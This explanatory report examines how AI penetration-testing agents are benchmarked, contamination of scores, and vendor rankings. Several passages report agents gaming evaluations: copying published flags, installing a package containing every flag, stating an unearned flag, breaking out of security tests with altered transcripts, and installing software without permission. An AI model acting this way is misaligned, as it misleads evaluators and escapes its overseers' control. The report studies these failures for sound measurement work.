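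Newer models had a larger effect than either specialised design. Codex went from 67.3% with GPT-5 to 92.3% with GPT-5.5, above the 91% that PentestGPT v2 reached with Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers also raised the spending limit from $0.75 to $5 per task, but GPT-5.5 solved 89 tasks for $0.75 or less each, so the higher limit explains little of the gain. Because 99 of the 104 tasks have been solved at least once, the benchmark can measure almost no further improvement from a new tool.

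### How much of the score belongs to the model?

The two studies support an argument that a buyer could make against paying for a specialised tool:

1. With the same model, a plain coding agent scores about as well as most specialised tools.
2. With the same agent, a better model raises the score a great deal.
3. Developers often introduce a new tool together with a newer model.
4. Therefore, much of a tool's published score probably belongs to its backbone model, and the developer can't credit the design without a test that separates the two.

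The first premise is sound for short web tasks, but the "plain" agents Codex, Claude Code and Kimi CLI are scaffolds too, with well-developed ways of running commands and managing memory. Codex's lead over Pi shows how much such a scaffold can matter. In the April experiment, scores with a single model ranged from 18 to 88 depending on the scaffold, a wider spread than the five models produced in either tool. A poor scaffold can therefore waste most of a model's ability. However, the evidence casts doubt on the value of adding security-specific planners, prompts and knowledge bases to an agent that already works well.

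The second premise also needs qualifying, because a model's benefit depends on the scaffold, as the results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini showed. The third is clearly true of comparisons between published scores, although some developers do test their systems with several models. The conclusion follows for the kind of task these two studies used, but there are good reasons not to extend it to penetration testing in general.

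Longer attacks are one reason. On the GOAD practice network, better planning and memory doubled the number of hosts that PentestGPT v2 captured. In the single trial on a university network, ARTEMIS scored over a third more than Codex with the same model, a larger relative advantage than MAPTA had on the web tasks. But CyAgent scored about half as much as Codex, so a specialised design did not guarantee success on a real network either.

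The April results on hard tasks suggest something similar. LuaN1ao won three of its eight hard flags, the baselines won one each and seven of the specialised tools won none. The evidence is limited, because all 15 systems together won only 14 hard flags in 120 attempts.

Peng and colleagues also examined the task with two linked flaws, where an agent has to remember the first flaw while it works on the second. They credit LuaN1ao and SickHackShark's success to the explicit records these tools kept of what they had found. Each tool completed the attack once in two attempts, but so did both baselines, which kept no such records. Three simple tools that had never completed the attack with DeepSeek did so reliably with Opus 4.6, so a stronger model made the records unnecessary on this task.

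Cost is a better argument for specialised designs. MAPTA solved more tasks than Codex with GPT-5 and cost about a quarter less. Codex's failed attempts cost an average of $0.51 and its successful ones $0.15, so a scaffold that gives up on hopeless attacks sooner could save a lot of money. In the April experiment, the average time for a successful attack on an easy task ranged from a few minutes for CTFSOLVER to more than an hour for newmapta. Using a better model instead can be expensive. Within CTFSOLVER, Opus 4.6 needed about a third as many tokens as DeepSeek-Chat on the easy and medium tasks, but its price per token was nearly 20 times higher for input and 60 times higher for output. The same work would cost roughly 7 to 20 times as much.

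Neither study's scoring rewards safety. A tool that refuses to leave the agreed scope, asks before changing data and keeps a reliable log earns no extra flags, and may capture fewer because of its caution. Such safeguards matter because, according to the April logs, VulnBot and the adapted PentestGPT installed external software packages without permission. Dhakal and colleagues ran their plain agents inside a restricted environment that hid the host computer, so even their test depended on controls outside the agent. A company that uses a coding agent for penetration tests would have to build or buy such controls.

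A buyer of a product for testing web applications could ask the vendor to run a plain coding agent on the same targets, with the same model and budget. If the product finds little more than the agent, the buyer is paying mainly for safety controls, reports and support, which may still be worth the price.

### What about commercial products?

The April results leave that question open for closed products, because Peng and colleagues included only tools with public source code. This excluded Horizon3's NodeZero and XBOW's own system, even though XBOW supplied the tasks. The restriction was reasonable, since they could not have changed a hosted service's backbone model or read its internal logs. A comparison of commercial products would have to treat each one as a complete package and measure its confirmed findings, false alarms, time and price.

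One test does include a closed product. In a 16-minute video, KK Mookhey of Transilience AI compares XBOW, Strix, Claude Code and two connectors that let a language model use established security programs. *AI for Pentesting* describes the video as the only primary source that compares all five in one session, but gives no results. Mookhey's company publishes penetration-testing tools for Claude Code, which are listed in the same catalogue, so he has a stake in the comparison. A single session would also show little about how much results vary between runs.

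## Why published scores cannot be compared directly

Most comparisons of penetration-testing tools combine scores that different developers measured on their own systems. Two such scores are comparable only if the tests had the same:

- tasks, in the same version
- backbone model
- budget of money, time or steps
- number of attempts at each task
- hints, including any access to source code
- access to the internet
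- rule for counting a success

A difference in any of these can change a score even if the tools are equally good.

### Two scores on the same benchmark

Shannon Lite is an AI agent that attacks web applications. According to Shannon's *Benchmark results*, it solved 96.15% of XBOW's 104 challenges, compared with about 85% for earlier AI agents and expert human testers. XBOW's own system is one of the earlier agents, but the two tests had little in common apart from the name of the benchmark:

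| Condition | XBOW's system, about 85% | Shannon Lite, 96.15% |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the tasks | The originals | A cleaned-up variant |
| Source code | Hidden from the agent | Open to the agent |
| Hints in the tasks | Left in | Removed |
| Age of the tasks | New, with no solutions online | Already public |

Access to the source code probably helped Shannon a great deal, while the missing hints made its job harder. Without measuring each effect, nobody can say how much of the 11-point gap would remain in a fair test. Shannon's developers disclose the source code access and the cleaned-up tasks, but readers won't see either in a ranking that lists only scores.

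Even a "hint-free" score is ambiguous, because the agent may still have been given XBOW's short description of each task. *XBOW Analysis*, from the documentation of another tool, pwnkit, claims that all published results, including Shannon's, were obtained with these descriptions. Shannon's developers may have removed hints from the applications and still supplied the descriptions. *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (2025) says that MAPTA's developers withheld the type of vulnerability from their agent, but that doesn't settle whether it saw the descriptions.

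Differences in models and budgets also make scores hard to compare. *AWE* (2026) compares the system AWE, which solved 51.9% of the tasks, with MAPTA, which solved 76.9%. The paper attributes MAPTA's lead to its freedom to run any code. But MAPTA used GPT-5 and AWE used Claude Sonnet 4, so the difference in models may explain some of the lead.

The AWE paper also emphasises that its system used 98% fewer tokens. The system cost only 64% less ($7.73 compared with $21.38) because its tokens were about 18 times as expensive on average. MAPTA's published cost per task, $0.206, is a mean, while PentestGPT v2's $0.18 is a median, so the two cannot be compared directly. A few expensive failures, like those of Codex, can pull a mean far above the median.

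The tasks may differ too, since each team makes its own repairs to the applications that no longer build. Some researchers use only part of the set. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) uses 30 tasks, and Red-MIRROR's developers tested their system on 50. With 30 tasks, one lucky success raises the score by more than three percentage points.

### Five tries at the same task

Repeated attempts raise a penetration-testing tool's score just as they raise an attack success rate. Suppose a tool has a 30% chance of solving a task on each of five independent attempts. The chance that all five fail is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so the tool has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Researchers call this five-attempt score pass@5 and the single-attempt score pass@1. A table that lists one tool's pass@5 next to another's pass@1 could make two identical tools look 53 percentage points apart.

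Real attempts aren't independent, mainly because tasks differ in difficulty, just as harmful requests do. Suppose a tool solves 20% of the tasks nine times out of ten, another 30% four times out of ten, and the remaining half never. Its average for one attempt is still 30%, but its pass@5 is:

0.2 × (1 − 0.1^5) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.6^5) = 0.48

The score rises to 48% instead of 83%, because extra attempts are wasted on the tasks the tool can't do.

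Codex shows the same pattern. With GPT-5, it solved 70 of XBOW's tasks in each of two runs. If every task had the same chance of success and the runs were independent, Codex would have solved about 93 tasks at least once and 47 both times. It actually solved 81 at least once and 59 both times.

Attempts can also affect one another. A tool that saves notes may do better on its second try, and an attack may leave a target easier to break into, as Sperisen and colleagues saw. Resetting the tool's memory and the target between attempts prevents both, but the model may still make the same wrong guess every time.

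"Best of three" can mean the score of the best complete run or the number of tasks solved in any of the three runs. For Codex with GPT-5, the best of two runs is 70 tasks, while the combined total is 81. The combined total is less useful to a client than it looks, because a benchmark's flag shows which attempt worked, whereas a client who runs a tool five times gets five lists of findings that somebody has to check.

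### Three routes to the answer

Contamination can happen before or during a test. A model's training data may include the tasks or their solutions. During the test, the model may find a solution by searching the web or in the test environment itself, for example in an old version of a file.

Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, tried to avoid all three by testing agents in live contests, whose tasks have no public solutions yet. They entered five contests in 2025 with two agents, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, and three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The agents shared one team account to avoid cluttering the scoreboard. Software between the agents and the contest kept each agent's progress separate and forwarded only the first correct flag for each task.

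The same agents also attempted 180 tasks from NYU CTF Bench, which reuses contest tasks from 2017 to 2023. Each agent had up to three attempts per task, with a budget of about $3 per attempt. On average, the agents solved 14.4% of the reused tasks and 6.3% of the live ones.

Lee and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of contamination from that of difficulty. Ratings from CTFtime, a site that tracks these contests, suggest that the two sets are about equally hard, but the ratings apply to whole contests rather than individual tasks, so the live tasks might still have been harder. The three models finished in the same order on both sets, so the old benchmark may still be useful for ranking, at least among these models.

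The effect of web search is much clearer. D-CIPHER solved 12.59% of the reused tasks without a search tool and 24.07% with one. These percentages match 68 and 130 successes in 540 combinations of task and model, a gain of 62. In the logs, Lee and colleagues found 71 attempts to cheat, 63 by copying a flag and 8 by following a published solution. If most of these attempts worked, cheating could account for nearly the whole gain. In one case, the agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contained every flag, and printed the one it needed.

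Search can be a legitimate part of solving a task. Human contestants often look up techniques, and on one task, D-CIPHER used a general guide to the relevant kind of attack and then broke into the program itself. Scores obtained under a ban on search would therefore underestimate what a tool can do for a client.

Lee and colleagues also told two of the models not to use prior knowledge of the tasks. The success rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%, which they take as a sign of contamination. This is weak evidence, because a model can't reliably ignore what it has memorized, and the instruction may have hurt its performance in other ways, just as extra security instructions coincided with lower scores for Codex.

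### Tracing each flag

A correct flag shows that the agent had the answer, but not how it got it. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, August 2026) used the agents' logs to find out. The study ran D-CIPHER with six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 tasks from four benchmarks. The agents produced 1,056 correct flags in 1,435 attempts.

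For each attempt, software arranged the log into a sequence of actions and results, and a judge model labelled each step. The method then looked for two events: the first real attack on the target and the first appearance of the flag. If the attack came first and the flag came from the target, the flag counted as the product of an executed attack. People reviewed all 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning. The published figures imply these totals:

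| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Executed attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out in the model's reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Exposed without an attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled or looked up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Guessed, leaked or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The bottom three rows make up the 16.2% that Milner and colleagues call unsupported. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the file it was supposed to analyse, so it called the task "well-known" and stated a flag anyway. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach its target and copied the flag from the contest organisers' public solution. Ordinary scoring counts both as successes.

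The labels seem fairly reliable. Security researchers reviewed a sample of 92 without seeing the labels, and agreed with 93.5% of the executed attacks and 86.7% of the exposed flags. Milner and colleagues also tried a simpler check, searching for suspicious keywords in the command that revealed the flag. It could not separate executed attacks from unsupported flags, because the same command can be legitimate analysis on one task and a shortcut on another. The search matched 28.2% of the executed attacks and 29.0% of the unsupported flags.

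The 1.6% is best read as a minimum for contamination, because a model that remembers a published solution can carry out the attack from memory, and the log will show a valid attack. D-CIPHER also ran in its default configuration here, whereas Lee and colleagues had given it a search tool and told it to use the tool.

Counting only executed attacks lowered the six models' scores by 17.4% to 22.6% and changed their order. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60, where 1 would mean no change. With only six models, a few tasks may be enough to change the order this much. The rule is also too strict for some tasks, since solving a cryptography puzzle by reasoning is legitimate.

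### Flaws in the test itself

Security benchmarks measure how well agents find weaknesses, and a capable agent may find them in the test itself. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that the test environment must be more secure than the target. If the target is a well-checked cryptographic library and the environment is an ordinary Linux computer, it may be easier for an agent to break out and read the answers than to find a flaw in the library. The paper cites an audit in which agents reached a 100% exploitation rate on well-known benchmarks, including SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench.

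They recommend restrictions outside the model, such as strong isolation and separate storage for the answers, because most benchmarks simply rely on the agent to attempt the intended task. They also suggest paying for an attempt to cheat. If an agent with a budget of $10,000 can't compromise the test, and honest solutions cost much less, the scores are more likely to reflect real ability.

An agent can also earn undeserved credit by accident. In one of their invented examples, an agent writes a program to test a target, that program crashes instead of the target, and the scorer counts the crash as a discovery. Using a flag avoids this mistake, but many tests of vulnerability discovery have no flag.

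A flaw in the test does not invalidate every score. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat a score as invalid only with evidence that the test exposed a shortcut, the agent used it, and the scorer gave credit for the result. The score would therefore stand if an agent opened a file of answers but never used them. They applied these criteria to 2,385 logs from 15 general agent benchmarks and found that, in 67% of the logs from one science benchmark, the test exposed a shortcut and the agent used it.

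### What the remedies leave open

| Remedy | What it achieves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Canary strings in task files | Developers can filter the files out of training data | Other people's write-ups may lack the string |
| A new random flag for each run | A memorised flag no longer works | A memorised method still does |
| Fresh tasks | No solutions exist yet | Each round may differ in difficulty |
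| Private tests | The tasks stay out of public training data | Outsiders can't check them |
| Trace review | Readers can see how the agent got the flag | Remembered attacks look genuine |
| Full disclosure of settings | Readers can see which conditions differ | The conditions still differ |

Abdelnabi and colleagues propose another use for canary strings, which is to hide random values in parts of the environment that an agent has no legitimate reason to visit. If one of these values appears in an agent's output, the agent has been there and its score is void. The method misses agents that visit those parts but don't reproduce the value.

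Private tests prevent less contamination than people often assume. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) point out in *Benchmark Contamination* that a secret task can be based on public material. For example, a company might write a private task about a flaw with a published CVE. Even if the task has never leaked, a model may know the flaw from the public report, and an agent with internet access during the test can look the report up. A model may also have practised on so many similar tasks that it recognises the pattern.

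Using new tasks is the best way to prevent agents from relying on memorised solutions, but it makes results hard to compare over time. An agent that solves 6% of the tasks in May and 9% in September may have improved, or the September tasks may have been easier. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest keeping a stable set of tasks for long-term comparison alongside a set that is regularly updated. If scores on the two sets start to diverge, the stable set may be contaminated.

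Trace review depends on accurate logs. Angulo and colleagues note that when OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test in July 2026, investigators found that the transcripts had been altered. Monitoring from outside the agent's environment is safer. Vendors of commercial tools may also refuse to publish logs because the logs can reveal how their products work.

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but researchers still neglect it. Angulo and colleagues audited model reports and evaluation papers from several fields and found that only 13% gave the budget for getting the best performance out of the model. This figure is rough because the two people who coded the documents often disagreed. Their proposed disclosure form accepts "unknown" as an answer, which is more useful than a blank.

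For penetration-testing tools, Dhakal and colleagues recommend reporting the exact model and settings, the benchmark version and any repairs made to it, the variation between runs, the costs, and the score of a plain coding agent using the same model. They also ask for enough logs to study the failures.

Publishing those logs can contaminate later tests. XBOW never released official solutions, and MAPTA's developers found none online in 2025. Shannon's developers have since published their agent's logs, which any agent with a search tool could use as solutions. Dhakal and colleagues made a sensible compromise by publishing the result of every attempt but only two sample logs, with the flags removed.

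### A perfect score

In *Mako* (July 2026), Narisetty and Kore reported that their company's system had solved all 104 of XBOW's tasks. Its main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as a backup for long runs. They planted a new random flag for each run and searched the application's responses for it, so Mako could not have invented or memorised the flags. Their evidence on that point is much better than a vendor's unsupported claim.

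The scores are hard to compare mainly because the systems had different numbers of attempts. When Mako failed a task, its developers' process was to examine the failure, build or improve a tool, test it on the same target, and run Mako again. By the end, about 50 of Mako's roughly 180 tools were new or improved. Narisetty and Kore acknowledge that some of these tools contain knowledge specific to the benchmark's applications, and that Mako solved a few tasks in some runs but not in others. Mako's score of 104 therefore counts all the tasks it eventually solved after practising on them, while Codex's 96 with GPT-5.5 counts the tasks it solved in a single run.

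Practice also explains why Mako needed a median of two steps for the hard tasks but 7.5 for the easy ones. The hard tasks were quick because Mako had tools built specifically for them. Narisetty and Kore conclude that difficulty disappears once an agent has the right capability and can find it. They may be right, but Mako would not have such purpose-built tools for a client's application.

Hints are an issue here too. Narisetty and Kore write that Mako starts with only a web address, but in one of their published logs, the model quotes a clue from the task's description and uses it to choose its attack.

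Narisetty and Kore list slightly lower scores for four other systems (103, 101, 100 and 100), and warn that the 103 is a vendor's claim without supporting data. These gaps are too small to rank the tools, since even Codex with GPT-5.5 succeeded on six tasks in only one of its two runs.

A better test of Mako would be to freeze its tools and run it once on applications its developers have never seen. Narisetty and Kore leave this for future work, and outsiders can't do it without the company's help because the system is closed.

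## What open and commercial mean, and who publishes the comparisons

Outsiders can't examine Mako, but they can download the 104 tasks its developers used to test it. HexStrike AI has the opposite arrangement. Anyone can read its code, but the decisions come from a model such as Claude or GPT, whose inner workings stay with its maker. Calling Mako "commercial" and HexStrike AI "open" leaves out half of each case. The two words aren't even opposites, since Strix is both an open-source agent and a hosted service. Openness has at least five parts:

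| Part | If it is open, an outsider can |
|---|---|
| Code licence | Read, change and reuse the software |
| Attack library | See exactly which attacks a test includes |
| Backbone model | Run the same version of the model |
| Test results | Check individual attempts as well as the total |
| Publication rights | Publish a comparison without the vendor's consent |

### Open in some respects, closed in others

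An open licence lets a user run a tool's code, but it doesn't give permission to use somebody else's model. Anthropic's commercial terms require customers and their users to follow the company's usage policy, so a tester who connects HexStrike AI to Claude has to comply with that policy as well as the tool's licence. Results also depend on the model. CTFSOLVER scored from 74 to 106 with different models in the April experiment. If a provider withdraws a hosted model, nobody can reproduce the scores obtained with it, even with the original code. A model with downloadable weights avoids this problem, although it may be weaker.

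Checking a result is also difficult when a provider offers the model only to approved users. Suppose a university publishes the full code of an agent that solves 100 of XBOW's tasks with such a model. Researchers without approval would have to use a different model, and if they got a lower score, they couldn't tell whether the original claim was wrong. Even researchers with approval may be unable to check the result, because a model can refuse the work, as Claude Code did in the trial on a university network.

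XBOW's benchmark is public, and researchers have used it to learn a lot about other tools. XBOW's product is closed, so they can't check the 85% score XBOW reported for its own system unless the company gives them access.

OpenHunterAI, another security tool, has public source code, but its licence bans commercial use (SPDX, *PolyForm Noncommercial License 1.0.0*, 2019). A student can study and run the code, but the ban rules the tool out for many companies. A consultancy, for example, would need a separate agreement to use it for paying clients. Developers usually call such software "source-available", because the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source doesn't allow a ban on business use.

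Promptfoo's code has the permissive MIT licence, but OpenAI, whose models many users will want to test, now owns the company. John-Mathews and Combessie, who sell a competing product, say this inevitably raises doubts about objectivity. Public code removes some of the doubt, because anyone can check whether a test treats OpenAI's models differently. But an owner could also neglect attacks that expose weaknesses in its own models, and a missing test is much harder to notice than a biased one. The same concern applies to Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's garak, since both companies also release language models. A team can reduce the risk by running a second tool from a different owner.

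A closed product may also consist largely of open parts. In a review on the research firm Gartner's website, a customer of Horizon3's NodeZero likes that it mainly uses open-source programs, whose code customers can audit. In another comment there, a customer complains that NodeZero's port-scanning method isn't fully known, so when its results differ from those of an open-source scanner, the customer can't tell which are correct.

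Some tools are neither open nor for sale. PentesterLab (2026), a training company, hears from its customers that many specialist testing firms are building their own AI pentesters. These firms may have years of web traffic and notes from past tests, including the failed attempts that a final report leaves out. Clients may benefit from such a tool without ever seeing it listed.

### Is an open tool better evidenced?

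Promptfoo's *Top Open Source AI Red-Teaming and Fuzzing Tools in 2025* gives the usual reasons for preferring open software: transparency, customisation, low cost and trust in the community's choices. Transparency can help researchers find faults. Without the code, they would have had trouble finding CHYing's unusable memory function or Giskard's faulty rule about the word "unethical".

The main objection is that someone who inspects a scoring rule can see how it might fail, but not how often it does. To find out, researchers have to label replies by hand or read logs, and few open tools get that much attention. Being open to inspection can also make a tool less useful, because model developers can train against a public attack library.

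A closed product that outsiders have tested properly would therefore have better evidence behind it than an open tool that nobody has examined. Much of the independent evidence so far is about open tools, because researchers could test them without asking permission. A vendor could provide similar evidence by letting an independent group test its product and publish the results, good or bad.

### The case for commercial tools

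Vendors usually defend their products by citing support, human checks and experience with private systems. On support, Mindgard's *41 Best AI Red Teaming Tools* calls open-source software a "deceptive bargain" because the user has to run the infrastructure, keep the attacks up to date and produce the reports. Staff time can cost more than a subscription. If an engineer costs $100 an hour and spends five hours a week on a free tool, the total is $26,000 a year. Annual plans for Strobes, a penetration-testing platform, start at $15,000, according to Jha's *Best AI Pentesting Tools in 2026*, published on Strobes' own site. But customers still have to read and fix the findings, so they would save only part of the $26,000.

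Mindgard also claims that open tools generally support only one or two types of test. This conflicts with its own table, which lists Promptfoo, PyRIT and DeepTeam as supporting both multi-turn attacks and tests of agents.

Tanner (2026), in *Best AI Pentesting Tools in 2026*, makes a more moderate case for StackHawk, which sells a conventional application scanner. He recommends open tools for research, learning and targeted tests, and commercial ones for a company's regular security work, partly because most open tools assume the user already knows how to do a penetration test.

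The argument for human checks is that people find new kinds of weakness and can judge which findings matter. Synack's *Best AI Red Teaming Tools to Find AI Security Vulnerabilities in 2026* promotes a service in which human researchers confirm every exploitable finding before the customer sees it. Synack cites a December 2025 Stanford benchmark in which the best autonomous agent missed a critical vulnerability that 80% of human testers found.

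That figure matches the university trial by Lin and colleagues. Synack doesn't mention that ARTEMIS still outscored nine of the ten professionals. The trial also took place on an ordinary computer network, so it is weak evidence about testing AI systems, the subject of Synack's page.

Adding human testers can more than double the price of a test. Stingrai, a vendor in Invicti's *Best agentic pentesting tools in 2026* (2026), charges $3,000 for one autonomous test of a web application and $6,800 for a test that adds human pentesters. The extra $3,800 could be good value if the human testers catch a serious flaw or save the developers from many false findings. A buyer could ask the vendor how often its testers have done either.

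Vendors can also learn from private systems that no public benchmark includes. Jha reports that NodeZero has run more than 170,000 tests in nearly 4,000 organisations. These figures are good evidence that companies are willing to use NodeZero on their own networks, but they don't show how many flaws it missed. For very sensitive targets, a commercial service may be a disadvantage. A reviewer on Gartner's site objects that NodeZero stores sensitive data in an environment outside the customer's control. An open tool with a downloadable model can keep everything on the customer's own computers.

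### Permission to publish

Customers who compare two products may not be free to publish the results. Horizon3's *Terms of Service* (2024) prohibit customers from publishing any benchmark of its service against competing products. Read literally, the clause would let a customer publish that Horizon3's NodeZero found seven of ten planted flaws, but not how a rival product did on the same test.

Horizon3's *Online Terms of Service* (2026) give customers a permanent right to use the reports and data from their tests. That right doesn't necessarily cover publishing a comparison, so a tester should check the full current terms or ask for written permission.

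Other companies restrict the comparison itself. Rapid7, a security vendor, bars customers from using its service for competitive analysis. White Circle (2026) doesn't let direct competitors use its platform without written consent. These rules may be meant mainly to stop rivals from copying a product, but they can also stop rivals from checking the company's claims about it.

Model hosts have similar rules, which can affect tests of open tools that use their models. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that monitors companies' terms, Fireworks AI prohibits competitive benchmarking. ConductAtlas also reports that if a customer of Amazon Web Services (AWS) Bedrock publishes a benchmark involving AWS services, AWS may benchmark the customer's products and publish the results, even if the customer's own terms forbid it. That seems fairer than a ban, though it could still discourage a small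 company from publishing.

When vendors ban customers from publishing test results without permission, the results that do get published can be misleading. Suppose ten customers compare a product with a rival, and the product wins four times and loses six. If the vendor allows only the wins to be published, readers will see four accurate reports of wins and none of losses. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which cover the code of Promptfoo, PyRIT, garak and DeepTeam, don't restrict the publication of test results.

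### Nine rankings and eight winners

A buyer who searches for the best tool will find many rankings by companies that sell one. The table below covers nine such pages from 2026, as they stood late that year. Besides the six already mentioned, it includes a comparison by the vendor Penligent, *What Are the Best AI Pentesting Tools?* by MindFort's chief executive (Veiseh, 2026), and Aikido's *Best 6 AI Pentesting Tools in 2026* (Camerlynck). The nine are not a random sample, so they can't show how common self-ranking is.

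| Page | Publisher | Date | Place of its own product | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mindgard | Mindgard | September | First of 41 | Vendor documents and public code |
| John-Mathews and Combessie | Giskard | June | First of 9 | Four questions of their own |
| Synack | Synack | 2026 | First of 8 | Comparison of features |
| Invicti | Invicti | September | First of 8 | Comparison of features |
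| Penligent | Penligent | About March | First of 8 | Public information |
| Veiseh | MindFort | Updated in October | First of 7 | Vendors' sites and documents |
| Jha | Strobes | 2026 | First of 12 | "Independently verified", with no verifier named beside the claim |
| Camerlynck | Aikido | 2026 | First of 6 | Claims of head-to-head wins, without results |
| Tanner | StackHawk | March | Outside the ranking of 5, in a section of its own | The company's opinion |

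Eight of the nine publishers put their own product first, and none claims to have ranked the tools by running them all on the same targets. Three different products lead the three lists of AI red-teaming tools, and five others lead five of the six lists of penetration-testing tools. Two more vendors also favor their own products. Corgea calls its product "the strongest fit" for packaged autonomous tests, and Intruder lists itself first.

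A publisher can rank its own product first without saying anything false by choosing criteria that favour it. Synack emphasises human validation, which it says no other product on its list offers. Veiseh emphasises automatic fixes, which MindFort provides. John-Mathews and Combessie insist that they did not write their four questions to match Giskard's product, but built the product after learning those lessons. This may be true, but the questions would favour Giskard either way.

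Some publishers acknowledge the limits of a ranking. Invicti says there is "no meaningful universal ranking" because the products test different things, and Penligent admits that public evidence doesn't support a single winner. Veiseh acknowledges that MindFort has less deployment history than Pentera, a competitor. Camerlynck, by contrast, lists Aikido's limitations as "None". According to Invicti, Aikido's own guidance distinguishes its tests from tests of internal networks and endpoints, which is a limitation for anyone who needs those tests.

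The pages also disagree about basic facts:

- **Aikido's price.** Camerlynck quotes $100 for a feature scan and $500 for a release scan. Invicti says Aikido publishes no separate price for its penetration tests.
- **XBOW's price.** Invicti found public prices of about $4,000 to $8,000 per test in September. Veiseh, whose page dates from the end of October, found only custom quotes, so XBOW may have changed its policy.
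- **XBOW's use of source code.** Invicti says customers can supply it, while Veiseh says XBOW offers no white-box testing.
- **Mindgard's services.** Synack says Mindgard has no managed service. Mindgard advertises red-teaming services, and John-Mathews and Combessie recommend it for managed ones.
- **garak's tests of agents.** Mindgard said in September that garak had none, although Agent Breaker came out by May.
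- **The sale of Promptfoo.** John-Mathews and Combessie date it to 2025, but OpenAI announced it in March 2026.

Agreement between the pages is also weak evidence, because their publishers copy entries from one another. For its September update, Mindgard added seven tools named in Google's AI-generated search summary and in rankings by Promptfoo, Confident AI and Synack. A tool can therefore appear on several lists without anyone having run it.

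Rankings by other publishers have different weaknesses. Slashdot's *Best AI Pentesting Tools of 2026*, a directory with user ratings, lists Aikido first with 231 ratings. Aikido also sells code and cloud scanners, so some of those users may never have run its penetration tests. AIYD's *Best AI for Penetration Testing* says its rankings of seven tools reflect "editorial testing", but a reader would need the targets, settings and results to judge that claim. Vendors' pages are still useful for making a shortlist, but a buyer should check each fact with the company that makes the tool.

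### CyberStrikeAI and the dispute over open release

Anyone, including criminals, can download an open tool. In February 2026, Amazon described an AI-assisted campaign against Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls and shared the address of a server linked to the attacker. *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, by the internet traffic monitoring company Team Cymru, reports that the server had been running CyberStrikeAI, one of the open tools in the April experiment. Traffic records also showed the server communicating with FortiGate firewalls.

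The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reported that the attacker used CyberStrikeAI "to execute the attacks". This goes further than Team Cymru's evidence, which places the tool and the traffic on the same server but doesn't show which program sent the traffic. The attacker could have used CyberStrikeAI for some of the scanning, for the break-ins or for neither.

Team Cymru found 21 internet addresses running the tool between 20 January and 26 February, 16 of them in China, Singapore or Hong Kong. Team Cymru calls this a sharp increase, because it saw little use of the tool when the code first appeared in November 2025. It also thinks Chinese state hackers may adopt the tool, because the developer has had contact with organisations linked to Chinese state security. These are reasonable grounds for watching the tool, but the count is a poor measure of misuse, because some of the addresses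 may belong to students, researchers or authorised testers, and one person may use several.

The main argument against releasing such tools is that they let less skilled people carry out complex attacks. Team Cymru expects CyberStrikeAI to have this effect. The RAND study of novices partly supports this concern, but the agent that succeeded in it was Claude Code, a general coding agent rather than a specialised attack tool.

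Both plain coding agents outscored CyberStrikeAI in the April experiment. This helps the case for open release, since attackers would still have good alternatives if CyberStrikeAI were withheld. However, the experiment tested only web challenges, and someone who wants to scan thousands of firewalls may care more about CyberStrikeAI's ready-made dashboard and its connections to more than 100 security programs.

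Open release also helps defenders. Authorised testers can use the tool to find weaknesses before an attacker does, and security teams can study how it works. Team Cymru recognised the servers because CyberStrikeAI identified itself in a banner, the text a service sends to anyone who connects. A private tool might have been harder to recognise, although an attacker with the source code could remove the banner.

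A stricter licence would probably do little to prevent misuse, because people who break into firewalls are unlikely to respect a ban on commercial use. Providers of hosted models have more control, since they can refuse requests or close accounts. But CyberStrikeAI also runs on DeepSeek's models, whose weights anyone can download, so an attacker doesn't need a provider. Developers can't recall a tool once it is public, but before release they could compare it with a plain coding agent on the same targets and hold back any parts that would give attackers a clear advantage.

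## What counts as one tool, and how quickly a count goes out of date

In *The Rise of AI Pentesting Agents*, Cankurt (2026) tried to list every notable open-source agent he could find by April, and counted "39+". His list omits CyberStrikeAI, although its code had been public for five months and journalists had already linked it to attacks on firewalls.

Other compilers reached very different totals. Hadrian's *The AI offensive security boom* (2026), from a company that sells automated attack testing, counts 70 open-source tools. Mindgard lists 41 tools for red-teaming AI systems, and Peng and colleagues chose 13 penetration-testing frameworks for their April experiment. Each total follows a different rule:

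| Count | What it covers | Cut-off | What gets a tool in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadrian, 70 | Open-source AI tools for attackers and testers | March 2026 | A place in one of seven categories |
| Cankurt, "39+" | Open-source penetration-testing agents | April 2026 | Being notable, and acting instead of only advising |
| Mindgard, 41 | Commercial, open-source and research tools | September 2026 | Usefulness in AI red-teaming exercises |
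| Peng and colleagues, 13 | Open-source frameworks for black-box tests | 1 January 2026 | Public code, a distinct design and the ability to finish a whole task |

Hadrian calls its 70 entries penetration-testing tools, but one of its categories is frameworks for red-teaming language models and another is language models without guardrails. Cankurt's catalogue has neither category. Peng and colleagues' figure of 13 isn't really a count of the field, because they wanted a representative sample. They also required each entry to have a distinct design, so ten near-copies of one agent could add only one entry.

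The four numbers add up to 163, but that total is not meaningful because it counts at least two tools twice and mixes programs that attack chatbots with programs that attack networks.

### From 39 to 15

Cankurt's total doesn't match his catalogue. The five tiers in his summary table have 6, 9, 6, 4 and 7 projects, which add up to 32. He mentions more than enough other projects in the article to make up the difference, including D-CIPHER, RapidPen and Claude Bug Bounty, but doesn't specify which he counted.

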